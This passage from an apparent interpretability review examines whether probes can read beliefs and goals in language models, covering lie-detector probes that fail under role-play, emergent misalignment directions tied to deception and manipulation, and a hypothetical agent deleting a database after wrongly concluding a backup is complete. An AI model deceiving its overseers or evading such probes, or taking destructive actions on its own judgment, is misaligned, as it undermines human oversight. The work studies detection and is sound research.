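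The direction may also never have represented belief and only coincided with it in ordinary prompts. The opposite-day test showed this for Lampinen and colleagues' original direction, and refitting removed only one source of confusion. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested eight existing probes for others. The researchers collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered either as a helpful assistant or as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many probes failed to identify the characters' falsehoods, especially when the true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

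To find out why, the researchers built three tests in which the false answer had a property that true answers usually have. The false answer was the more likely continuation in one test, the answer a character privately believed in another, and the answer that obeyed an instruction in the third. For example, a prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rate "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]". Every existing probe failed at least one test. A new linear probe, trained on data that included answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three and was also the best at separating truth from falsehood when the models were in character.

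The new probe's success suggests that role-play and a mislabelled direction are both part of the explanation. A model can still represent the facts while playing a character, but a badly trained probe tracks the character's claims instead. Applying the new probe to the chakra conversation would help show whether Gemma still represented the facts about chakras at the end.

### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer

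A direction could keep its meaning in every context and still have no effect on what the model does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility for the general truth direction that Bürger and colleagues had proposed. They prompted Gemma-2-9B to answer "True" or "False" deceptively.

They broke the probe's reading down with an SAE of 16,384 features. If w is the probe's direction, fᵢ is the activity of feature i and dᵢ is that feature's direction, then

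w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w · dᵢ).

The researchers ranked the features by the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. They also ranked them by how strongly a small change in fᵢ would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. The researchers then removed different sets of features and counted how many answers changed.

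| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| 16 features near the top of both rankings | 12% |
| The 16 features most closely aligned with the probe | 6% |
| 16 features chosen for both alignment and activity | 18% |
| 16 random features | 1% |
| The whole truth direction | 18% |

A feature can point in the same direction as the probe but rarely be active, in which case removing it makes little difference. Researchers who explain a probe by naming its best-aligned features may therefore be describing the wrong ones. Removing the truth direction itself changed almost a fifth of the answers, so it does have a causal role, although the paper's title could suggest otherwise.

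It is less clear that the direction acts as a belief would. When the researchers removed the 16 features near the top of both rankings, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to make the model more likely to answer with the word "True", but the experiment covered only one layer of one model and did not test whether they also affect plans or inferences. The 82% of answers that did not change when the researchers removed the whole direction may have relied on the same information stored elsewhere.

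### Belief dominance and what it measures

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, measured the competition between two possible answers while a model reasons. In a typical case, the prompt states that the capital of France is New York, then asks for the capital. The researchers take an activation from the model's reasoning and insert it into a separate run of the same model, after the words "Sure, I'll tell you about". If the text that follows mentions Paris, they count the activation as encoding Paris. The belief dominance (BD) of Paris is the share of activations that encode it, across layers and positions, and the quantity of interest is

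BD(Paris) − BD(New York).

In Gemma 3 27B, the median difference between the correct answer and the false one was 0.45 when the prompt contained no false claim and −0.35 when it asserted one. The difference was −0.40 when the prompt attributed the claim to an encyclopaedia and −0.22 when it attributed the claim to an anonymous Reddit post. The difference fell less in Llama 3.3 70B, from 0.61 to 0.21 after a plain assertion. It predicted the final answer in 90% of cases, compared with 73% for counting how often the written reasoning mentioned each candidate answer.

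The researchers also found causal evidence by repeatedly adding an activation that encoded the answer the model had not chosen. This shifted the model's preference towards that answer in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. A slightly stronger intervention changed the final answer in 28% of cases.

The evidence that belief dominance affects the model's decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence for many probe readings. But Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation of a concept that guides the response, whether or not the model takes anything to be true. In Gemma, New York-type answers dominated most strongly, at −0.49, when the model was prompted to treat the user's claims as authoritative. A model following that instruction might accept the claim only for the sake of the task, as Friedman and Duede's coding agent might accept that a backup is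 complete.

The same researchers tested whether models could monitor their own belief dominance. After seeing examples, Gemma and Llama classified their scores as low, medium or high with 42% to 54% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) got 48% to 57% with linear classifiers given only the input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". These embeddings are the lists of numbers that a model assigns to tokens before any layer processes them, so they contain no information about the conflict in the prompt. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers pick up how common the names are.

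This weakens the evidence for self-monitoring, but it doesn't show that belief dominance has no effect on answers. Singh and colleagues accept that the representation affects behaviour. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also found that, when Gemma's and Llama's scores disagreed, each model predicted its own scores better than the other's. But each might have relied on its own familiarity with the names. This matters for a law about belief because equal scores may not indicate equally strong beliefs about a famous city and an obscure one.

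### How a model separates a character's belief from the facts

A researcher who can decode "Paris" from an activation may still not know whose view it represents. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked what color the cup is. The researchers looked for the parts of the computation that keep belief and reality separate in Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

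Researchers found a small set of directions in the model's activations that carries the colour. When they copied the activation along these directions from a prompt about a red cup into one about a blue cup, the model's answer changed to red. They had found the directions using only questions about what a character named Anna believes, but the same directions had 87% to 95% of their usual effect on questions about reality. These directions therefore control which colour the model gives, but they don't distinguish a believed colour from a real one.

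The separation happens at the last token of the question. The researchers copied the activation along a different set of directions, from a prompt about someone's belief into a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour. In every test, the model answered with the colour Anna believed was right, never the colour from the other prompt. Another set of directions did the same for reality. Each set had at most 16% of this effect when used in place of the other. Removing the belief set from OLMo-2's normal processing reduced its accuracy on Anna's belief from 96% to zero, so the model relies on it.

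This resembles an arrangement the theory of prediction allows, in which a model stores a writer's belief and the facts in the same format. A decoded "blue" need not be anyone's belief until the question selects a point of view. However, in one Qwen model, a probe on the colour token classified with perfect accuracy whether the colour belonged to the clause about belief or the one about reality. The model therefore encodes this information near the colour value, but outside the directions that control which colour it gives.

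In these prompts, "reality" is only what the text says about an imaginary cup, and Steele and colleagues used a few simple sentence templates. They did not test whether the same directions separate what a character believes from what the model learned in training, and they take no position on whether any of these states is a belief by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. But their results show that M would have to include the selection of a point of view as well as the selected value.

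### When correct beliefs don't lead to good moves

The grid-world agent that Okcu and colleagues studied often moved badly even when every probe of its activations correctly identified its situation. They measured this with the belief-action gap, which is the value of the best action under the decoded belief minus the value of the action the agent took:

gap = max E[value of an action] − E[value of the chosen action].

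E is the average over the possible situations, weighted by the decoded probabilities. For example, suppose a probe gives 80% probability to a situation where going right is worth 1 and going up is worth 0, and 20% to one where the values are reversed. Going right has an expected value of 0.8 and going up 0.2, so an agent that goes up has a gap of 0.6.

Across all 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model choose without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The decoded beliefs became less accurate after reasoning. Accuracy fell from 100% to 89.5% on unseen states for the probe of whether the agent held the key, and from 35% to 13% for the probe of its exact location. Reasoning seems to have made the agent's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

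However, the size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers estimated the agent's values separately before and after reasoning. The pre-reasoning estimates predicted its moves only slightly better than guessing, so part of the initial gap may come from a poor estimate of what the agent wanted.

Other results don't depend on those values. The researchers tracked the model's preferred move during its reasoning and, in a smaller sample, repeatedly asked it six questions about its current situation. The preferred move changed 682 times, but any of the six answers changed between correct and incorrect in only 14 of those cases. Adding one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, however, often changed its preference. This worked every time when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, and 63% of the time when that probability was at least 95%.

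Editing the activations towards a particular move succeeded in only 3.6% of cases, no better than a random edit of the same size. But these edits used directions associated with moves, not with the key or the door, so they don't show what would happen if a researcher changed only the agent's belief that the door was open. That would test more directly whether the belief guides the agent's actions.

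### What the conditions would have to include

The conditions K in the candidate law already had to require ordinary wording and a direct question. They would also have to exclude instructions to say false things and conversations that draw the model into a role, and specify whose point of view the question concerns. Because decoded information can change as the model reasons, they would have to specify where and when to take the reading too. A law that predicts actions would also need to include the model's goals and the text of its reasoning.

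Most of these conditions are easy to check in advance, but the one about roles is not. A conversation can change how a model represents one subject without explicitly telling it to play a character. Asking a few generic questions along the way wouldn't reveal the problem, because Gemma still represented those answers normally while its representations of chakras reversed. If K simply required that the model had not adopted a role, K would rely on a claim about the model's attitudes, much as Davidson's argument would lead us to expect.

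Researchers could avoid this by limiting the law to fresh conversations in which a neutral assistant answers a direct question. The law could still predict how a new model represents statements nobody has tested, and a developer could compare that reading with what the model says later in a long conversation.

But such a law would not cover beliefs that depend on the conversation. An agent might delete a database because it has concluded, after hours of work, that the backup is complete. In a fresh conversation it would have no view about that backup, so the developer would have to read the belief in the context that K excludes. Better probes may be more useful here than further exclusions. If the probe that tracked the facts across 15 characters also works in long agent tasks, researchers could drop the condition about roles instead of defining it.

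## Whether goals can be read in the same way

Researchers train truth probes on sentences they can label as true or false, but they have no comparable labels for a model's goals. They can tell a model to pursue a goal and label the example with that instruction, but they don't know whether the model has adopted the goal.

Behaviour is a poor substitute for labels of what an agent wants. An agent that tidies up a database might want to help its user, finish quickly or score well on a test. Failure is ambiguous too, because an agent that never reaches a target may not want to reach it or may not know how.

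There is no agreed list of what to look for. Friedman and Duede describe one attempt, by Cappelen and Dever, which lists eight typical features of desire. For example, a system that desires something tends to act to bring it about, take pleasure in it, believe it is good, and notice relevant information. A system needs only "enough" of the eight to count as desiring something, so this account has no clear threshold either.

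### What past behaviour leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved limits on how much an agent's past behaviour can reveal about its choices in a new environment, in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent has a causal model of the world, chooses the action that is best according to that model, and is right about the effects of its actions in its training environment.

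In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure level. A works for half of these patients and B for all of them. Among the other 60%, each treatment works for a third. A new drug then gives every patient the same blood pressure level as the 40%. The best treatment now depends on how the other 60% would respond at that level, but the training records contain no information about this because those patients never had it.

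If all of them would respond to B and none to A, B would work for 100% of patients and A for 20%. If the reverse were true, B would work for 40% and A for 80%. The AI's own estimates could therefore lie anywhere in the range

−0.4 ≤ (success rate of B) − (success rate of A) ≤ 0.8.

An observer can't rule out either treatment, even with unlimited records from training.

This calculation assumes that the AI wants the outcome its trainers measured. If it instead has its own idea of health, which is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases that the trainers count as healthy, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If nothing connects the two ideas of health, the range runs from −1 to 1, so past behaviour doesn't rule out any value. The same happens if the AI knows that part of its environment has changed but the observer has no information about how.

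These limits are worst-case because they allow for every causal model that fits the data, including some that training may be very unlikely to produce. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range, and so would finding out which causal model it uses. The result therefore supports looking inside the agent, but it doesn't show that researchers will find a goal there.

### An agent looking for a square

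*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used behavioural tests and probes to study gpt-oss-20b, which Okcu and colleagues also studied in a grid world. In Arghal and Chen's experiment, the model received the whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time.

The researchers compared the model's moves with those on the shortest paths. The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on grids seven squares wide to 79% on grids 15 squares wide, and from 100% on open grids to 67% in mazes. The model presumably wanted to reach the square just as much in a maze, so anyone who judged its goals only by its success would have mistaken difficulty for lack of interest.

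A better test changes the grid but not its difficulty. The researchers rotated and reflected grids, swapped rows with columns, and exchanged the start and goal squares. None of their measures changed significantly. This is evidence against the model relying on simple habits, such as usually moving right, which would help in one orientation and hurt in another.

Arghal and colleagues also added keys. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. On grids with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key from one of them in 67% of runs. They suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of games described in its training data. An observer could equally say that the model has a weak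 desire for keys, or that it mistakenly believes a key might be useful, and its choices alone don't settle which description is right.

The researchers then trained a small non-linear network to read the contents of each square from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The network classified about 70% to 76% of squares correctly. On the grid size where it did best, a linear probe classified only 39% correctly. The decoded positions of the agent and the goal were usually slightly wrong, but the average error was less than two squares even on the largest grids.

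On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than the lack of a goal. However, there are only four moves, and several may be optimal at once, so some matches would occur by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded one overall, so the probe missed information the model was using.

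Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once, so it couldn't use earlier moves to predict later ones. It got the first move right 42% of the time using activations from before the model reasoned and 66% using those from after, compared with 25% for guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before reasoning were more informative. The map also became harder to decode after reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%. Reasoning seems to replace a rough map and a longer plan with a sharper choice of the next move. A law about goals, like one about beliefs, would have to specify when to take the reading.

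The evidence that the model uses these states is weak. Its moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations at the grid tokens is similar to showing the model another grid.

Even a perfect probe of the goal's position would show only that the model represents where the square is, not that it wants to reach it. A model told to avoid the square would need the same information. The study also covers only one model, so it can't show whether any of these states recur in other models.

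### Plans in game-playing networks

Stronger causal evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and a bad push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in planning procedure. Probes found plans in the network's activations, and changing those plans changed what it did. The plans appeared in training at about the same time as the network began to play better when given extra computation before moving. It formed them in a way that resembled a search running forwards and backwards at once.

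*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studied the same type of network and also found that its internal plan predicted and drove its moves. The network improved the plan with each internal step, but it did not generate several complete plans and pick the best. The main findings held in a smaller version of the network but only partly in one with a different architecture, so the same planning mechanism may not recur across designs.

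These studies find plans, and a plan can be easier to detect than the goal behind it. Every Sokoban puzzle has the same objective, so the network never has to represent it as one option among several. The objective could be built into the weights as a tendency to form plans that put boxes on marked squares. In Chalmers's terms, the plan would be occurrent and the goal dispositional, so probes of the activations might not find the goal.

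### Planned rhymes and the conditions for intention

Intentions lie between goals and plans. Iwan Williams's doubts about Claude's planned rhymes come from a wider assessment of whether two kinds of internal state meet five conditions for intention, drawn from Bratman's work. An intention should work to bring about what it represents, be able to concern the distant future, be abstract enough to carry out in different ways, involve commitment, and fit into a system of other plans.

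One candidate was the function vector. When a model infers a task from a few examples in its prompt, researchers can average the outputs of the attention heads that matter most and add the averages together. The resulting vector makes the model perform the task. The other candidate was the set of features for a word that a model plans to use as a rhyme. According to Friedman and Duede, Williams found that both plausibly meet the first condition and the condition on abstraction. Both can also concern words at least ten tokens ahead, which is some evidence that they are directed at the future. It was less clear whether they meet the conditions on commitment and fit with other plans, partly because of the rival rhyme. Williams calls the overall result "mixed" in the abstract on PhilPeople.

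Friedman and Duede's reply about fallback plans suggests an experiment. If the rival word is a fallback, the model should switch to it when something in the line rules out the first choice, and only then. If the model is only weakly committed to its first choice, irrelevant changes to the line should often make it switch.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested whether rhyme plans also appear in Qwen-3 models. They count a representation as a plan only if it causes a later word and shapes the words leading up to it. For example, a model planning to write "accountant" should first write "an" instead of "a". The ability to plan grew with model size, but even the larger models seldom planned far ahead in rhyming couplets.

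In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that a probe at the line break between the two lines of a couplet could predict the coming rhyme in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested. They then replaced the activation there with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in the other models, because they kept drawing on the last word of the first line. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that steering at the line break also worked in Gemma 2 9B and Claude Haiku. But the same information can be decoded from models that don't use it in the same way, so a law that identified an intention by a probe at the line break would be wrong about most of them.

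### A shared direction for misalignment

The best evidence that something like a goal recurs comes from emergent misalignment. In 2025 Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on different narrow sets of harmful data. For each set, they subtracted the average activation for aligned answers from the average for misaligned answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting directions were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Researchers can compare these directions without a rotation because the fine-tuned models start from the same weights and so largely keep the same coordinates.

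Two later studies support this convergence in Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found that fine-tuning moved the activations of all three models in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes to the weights. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) ranked 368 attention heads in each of three smaller models by how far they pushed activations along the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Restoring the original outputs of each model's top five heads reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23% in the medical model, 51% to 13% in the financial model and 42% to 11% in the sports model. Restoring random heads from the same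 layers had much less effect. The test used only nine prompts, but it is evidence that the models share part of the mechanism as well as the direction.

Li and colleagues found a limit to this convergence when they repeated the comparison with more varied training data:

| Base model | Fine-tuning data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
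| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

The directions agreed when both datasets looked like ordinary chat. In Olmo, removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised them to 15.3%. A developer who relied on one direction for every kind of misalignment could therefore make a model more misaligned. Nadaf found that directions agreed, as did Haseeb and Tahir, but their results do not contradict this because all their fine-tuned models had learned from advice in chat form.

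Li and colleagues found the pattern in two model families, but they compared directions only within each family. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used SAEs to examine four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the characters people use to get around a model's safeguards. Steering individual features could make aligned models misaligned and largely restore alignment in misaligned ones. This suggests that similar kinds of features matter in different models, though features with similar descriptions may play different roles.

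### Goal, trait or style

A direction that produces harmful answers might represent a goal (such as hurting the user), a character trait (such as recklessness), or only a style of output. Haseeb and Tahir warn that their direction may partly encode the content or style of the answers.

Nadaf tried to separate trait from style. He gave the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning, the same response twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. The words of the response were identical, so the difference in activations came from the description. Nadaf did this in four domains, including code, and found a set of directions that they shared. About 82% of this set lay outside a similar set for differences in style, such as formal and casual speech, but the overlap was still much larger than chance.

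Keeping activations off these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. These results are good evidence that the directions affect more than wording. But keeping activations off them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was trained to give, so the effect may not be specific to broad misalignment. The method is also unlikely to identify a goal, because the two speakers differed in how careful they were, not in what they wanted.

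*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise interprets emergent misalignment as a change in character, because the behaviour persists across contexts while the model keeps its abilities. Li and colleagues disagree, because they found that models fine-tuned on insecure code gave less harmful answers to prompts whose activations in the original model were further from those of the training data. Models prompted to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. These findings count against a single evil character that governs every answer, but a trait can depend on the situation, as when someone is reckless with money and careful at work.

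Other findings make a single character less likely. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful data. Of the versions that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models and found that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in how often they showed each kind.

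A researcher could tell goal, trait and style apart by changing which action leads to which result. Suppose steering along the direction makes a model recommend a risky investment. The researcher then changes the facts so that the risky investment is sure to make money and the cautious one is sure to lose it. A model that wants the user to lose money should now recommend the cautious investment, while a reckless model should still prefer the one that looks risky. If the direction affects only style, the model should recommend whatever it would have recommended without steering, in a different tone. The researcher would repeat the test with other ways of losing money, including some that require several steps, to rule out a narrow habit.

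Li and colleagues, Nadaf, and Haseeb and Tahir mostly scored how harmful individual answers were, and those scores can't distinguish between these possibilities. The proposed test works only if the model understands which investment will lose money, so a researcher would have to establish what the model believes about the investments before concluding anything about what it wants.

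## What the comparison with neuroscience supports and where it fails

Researchers on all sides borrow from neuroscience. Those who expect networks to share features point to features that also occur in animals. Trott based his five axes of correspondence partly on how neurophysiologists classify cells, and Friedman and Duede took their case for putting behaviour first from a paper about brains. Each comparison relies on a different similarity between brains and networks, so one can be sound even if another is not.

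### A detector that researchers found in networks first

No two brains are identical, but neuroscientists can generalise because similar responses recur from one animal to the next. In the primary visual cortex, for example, "simple cells" respond to stripes at a certain angle only if the light and dark bands fall in particular places, while "complex cells" respond to such stripes wherever the bands fall.

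If artificial networks and animals develop the same responses, the likely reason is something they have in common, such as the structure of natural images. Curve detectors are only weak evidence of this because, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) points out, scientists had already found them in animals, so finding them in a network was not very surprising.

High-low frequency detectors are a better test because nobody expected them. The same article describes 15 of them in one early layer of InceptionV1. Each takes input from two groups of earlier neurons, one responding to fine detail and the other to smooth areas, and responds when an image patch has fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. In four network designs, the detectors lie between 29% and 33% of the way through.

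Five years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues reported something similar in mice (*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, 2026). They recorded thousands of neurons while awake mice looked at 5,100 photographs, then trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's responses. For each neuron, they used the network to design 20 images that differed from each other as much as possible but were all predicted to activate the neuron strongly. When they showed these images to the same mice, the neurons responded on average 75% as strongly as they did to their single best image, while the network had predicted 85%.

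For many neurons, the designed images had one part that could contain any sample of a certain texture and another that had to contain a fixed pattern. About 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons preferred finer detail in the textured part. Ding and colleagues write that this "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks.

This result is striking because researchers had described the feature in networks before it was found in animals. But the match is not exact, since the mouse neurons require a particular pattern on one side, while the network's detectors respond to smooth areas in general. The evidence that the neurons prefer boundaries between fine and coarse detail also comes from the artificial network used in place of the mice, not from the mice. Ding and colleagues did not show that the mouse brain builds these responses from the same two components, so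 by Olah and colleagues' standard for universality, they matched the responses but not the circuit.

The finding therefore supports a limited form of the universality hypothesis, that similar inputs and tasks can produce similar responses in very different systems. The finding concerns early vision, where the input has regularities that any visual system could use. Nobody has found a comparable match for a state that represents a proposition as true.

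### Many circuits for one rhythm

Other work on animals shows how different the mechanisms behind the same behaviour can be. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied a small group of nerve cells in lobsters that produces a steady rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire in a fixed order. They simulated a simplified circuit with one neuron of each type and seven connections. They used five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third, and gave four of the connections five possible strengths and the other three six. The number of possible circuits was

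(5 × 5 × 6) × (5⁴ × 6³) = 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000.

To decide which circuits worked, Prinz and colleagues measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, in 99 real lobsters, and required a simulated circuit to fall within the normal range on all 15. The 452,516 circuits that passed were only 2.2% of the total, but they included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven connections could have any strength from zero to the highest value tested, which was strong enough to hold the receiving neuron at an almost fixed voltage. Prinz and colleagues then selected circuits whose rhythms differed by less than 10% on every feature, and most of the connections still varied over the full range.

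The seventh connection, by contrast, was weak or absent in 99.9% of the working circuits, and it is weak in real lobsters too. The speed of the rhythm also depended largely on the neuron that sets the pace. So some generalisations held for nearly all the circuits, even though they had little in common when compared part by part. Interpretability researchers could look for a law in the same way, by asking what every working solution shares. The 11 connections that Chen and colleagues found in every circuit for choosing a name are a small example.

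In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of simulations can show how real circuits are built. Prinz and colleagues themselves point out that a lobster's circuit must also work when chemicals in its body change how the neurons behave, which could rule out many of the simulated circuits. A language model faces a similar constraint because the same weights have to perform many tasks.

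Real animals can differ even more than these simulations, because they may use different algorithms. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of barn owls and gerbils, which both work out whether a sound comes from the left or the right. In the owl, signals from the two ears travel along paths that delay them by different amounts, and certain neurons fire when both signals arrive together. Which neuron fires indicates where the sound came from. Gerbils use a different algorithm and a different circuit. A law about how owls locate sounds would therefore be false of gerbils, even if it held for every owl studied.

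### What an active region reveals

Many brain-scan studies infer a mental process from activity in a particular region. For instance, if earlier studies found a region active during language tasks, researchers who see it active in a new study may conclude that the participants were using language. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this reverse inference. He points out that it is strictly valid only if the region is active exactly when the process is taking place, a condition with the same form as the candidate law about belief.

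Without such a law, the inference can only be a matter of probability, and Bayes' rule gives its strength:

P(language | active) = P(active | language) · P(language) / P(active).

P(language) is the probability, before seeing the scan, that the task involves language. P(active) is the probability that the region is active, whether or not the task involves language.

Poldrack estimated these numbers for Broca's area, a region that scientists have long associated with language, from a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons.

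| Type of comparison | Total | Region active | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 869 | 166 | 19.1% |
| Other | 2,353 | 199 | 8.5% |

If language is as likely as not beforehand, the probability after seeing activity is

(0.191 × 0.5) / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69.

The Bayes factor, which is the amount by which the evidence multiplies the odds, is 0.191/0.085, or about 2.3. By a common convention, anything below 3 is weak evidence. If the prior probability were 0.1, seeing activity would raise it to just 0.2. Poldrack got a factor of 4.5 when he used a cube 4 millimetres wide instead of 20, and 1.7 when he used one 40 millimetres wide, so activity in a smaller region is stronger evidence.

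The same arithmetic applies to a lie detector based on a probe. Suppose a probe flags 95% of a model's lies and 5% of its honest statements (these numbers are invented). Its Bayes factor is 19, which counts as strong evidence. But if only one statement in a thousand is a lie, the probability that a flagged statement is a lie is

(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) = 0.019.

About 98% of the alarms would be false. A developer could still use such a probe to choose which statements to check, but not to conclude that the model had lied.

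Interpretability researchers can measure a probe's selectivity much better than Poldrack could measure a brain region's, because they can run a model on as many prompts as they like instead of relying on other laboratories' published results. But they don't know how often a model lies in ordinary use, or whether the probe is as selective there as in their tests.

Interpretability research also faces a problem that Poldrack had with categories. His database had only broad labels such as "language" and "memory", which probably don't match the way the mind is organised. Friedman and Duede mention a similar problem with Othello-GPT, where researchers got very different results when they labelled the squares relative to the player whose turn it was ("mine" and "yours") instead of by colour. "True" might likewise be a category that researchers use but the model doesn't.

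Henson (2006) describes another way to use brain scans, which he calls forward inference. Researchers find two theories that disagree about whether two tasks involve the same processes, then check whether the tasks produce qualitatively different patterns of activity. They don't need to know what any one region does. The same method could help test whether a model is in a different state when it asserts something in character than when it asserts it sincerely. The prompts would have to match closely, though, because any difference in wording also changes the activations.

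### Complete access to a microprocessor

Neuroscientists often blame their difficulties on a lack of data. Jonas and Kording tested how much complete data would help in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated chip from an early games console, treating three video games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*, as its behaviours. They knew the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, and engineers already understood how the chip worked.

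"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first describes removing transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game from starting, while removing any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Some of the others were necessary for only one game. These transistors do simple jobs such as helping to add numbers, but a researcher who saw only the results of removing them might wrongly conclude that one was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

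Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, although the five they examined had no direct role in setting it. A probe can mislead in the same way, by finding information that the model does not use for the purpose a researcher assumes. Another method reduced the whole chip's activity to six components, much as an SAE describes activations with a limited set of features. Some components closely matched real signals, such as the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory, but they did not reveal how the chip processes instructions.

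The study gives good reason to doubt that complete records will be enough to explain a system. Krakauer and colleagues make the same point about a species of roundworm. Scientists know its genome and every connection between its neurons, but still can't fully explain its behaviour.

However, the methods had little chance of succeeding in this experiment. The chip was only starting up the games and nobody was playing them, so Krakauer and colleagues object that there was hardly any behaviour to explain. Jonas and Kording accept that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Interpretability researchers often isolate one operation, such as copying a word. They can also insert a state from one run of a model into another, which is a more precise test than removing a part.

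Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems that people already understand. Interpretability researchers do this with small networks trained on arithmetic or logic. This is harder for belief, because no engineer can look up what a language model believes. Slocum and colleagues came closest by implanting beliefs in models, but their tests of whether a model had really acquired a belief sometimes gave conflicting results.

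### Electric fish and the choice of task

Krakauer and colleagues argue that researchers should usually analyse a behaviour carefully before looking for the circuit behind it. In one of their examples, researchers understood a circuit unusually well but still missed part of how the brain worked.

Some fish find objects in the dark by generating a weak electric field and sensing distortions in it. If two of these fish produce fields at the same frequency, they change frequency to avoid jamming each other. Experimenters triggered this response by playing a fish's own field back to it at a slightly different frequency. Walter Heiligenberg then traced the circuit from sensation to movement.

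After that, researchers usually studied these fish by distorting the field across the whole body. But fish treat such distortions as communication from other fish, whereas prey distort only a small part of the field. Researchers did not fully appreciate this difference until they tracked fish catching prey and calculated the signals that reached the brain. When they applied small, local distortions, they discovered a filtering system in the hindbrain that processes these signals differently.

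Research on truth probes may have a similar gap. Lampinen and colleagues tested a direction that had worked on isolated questions, and it reversed during a conversation about chakras.

The fish research also shows why studying behaviour alone isn't enough. Researchers learned which signal to try by watching the hunt, but they had to study the brain to find the filter. Williams and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about neural networks and suggest looking for patterns in a model's mistakes that only a certain algorithm would produce, then using those patterns to guide the search for its mechanism.

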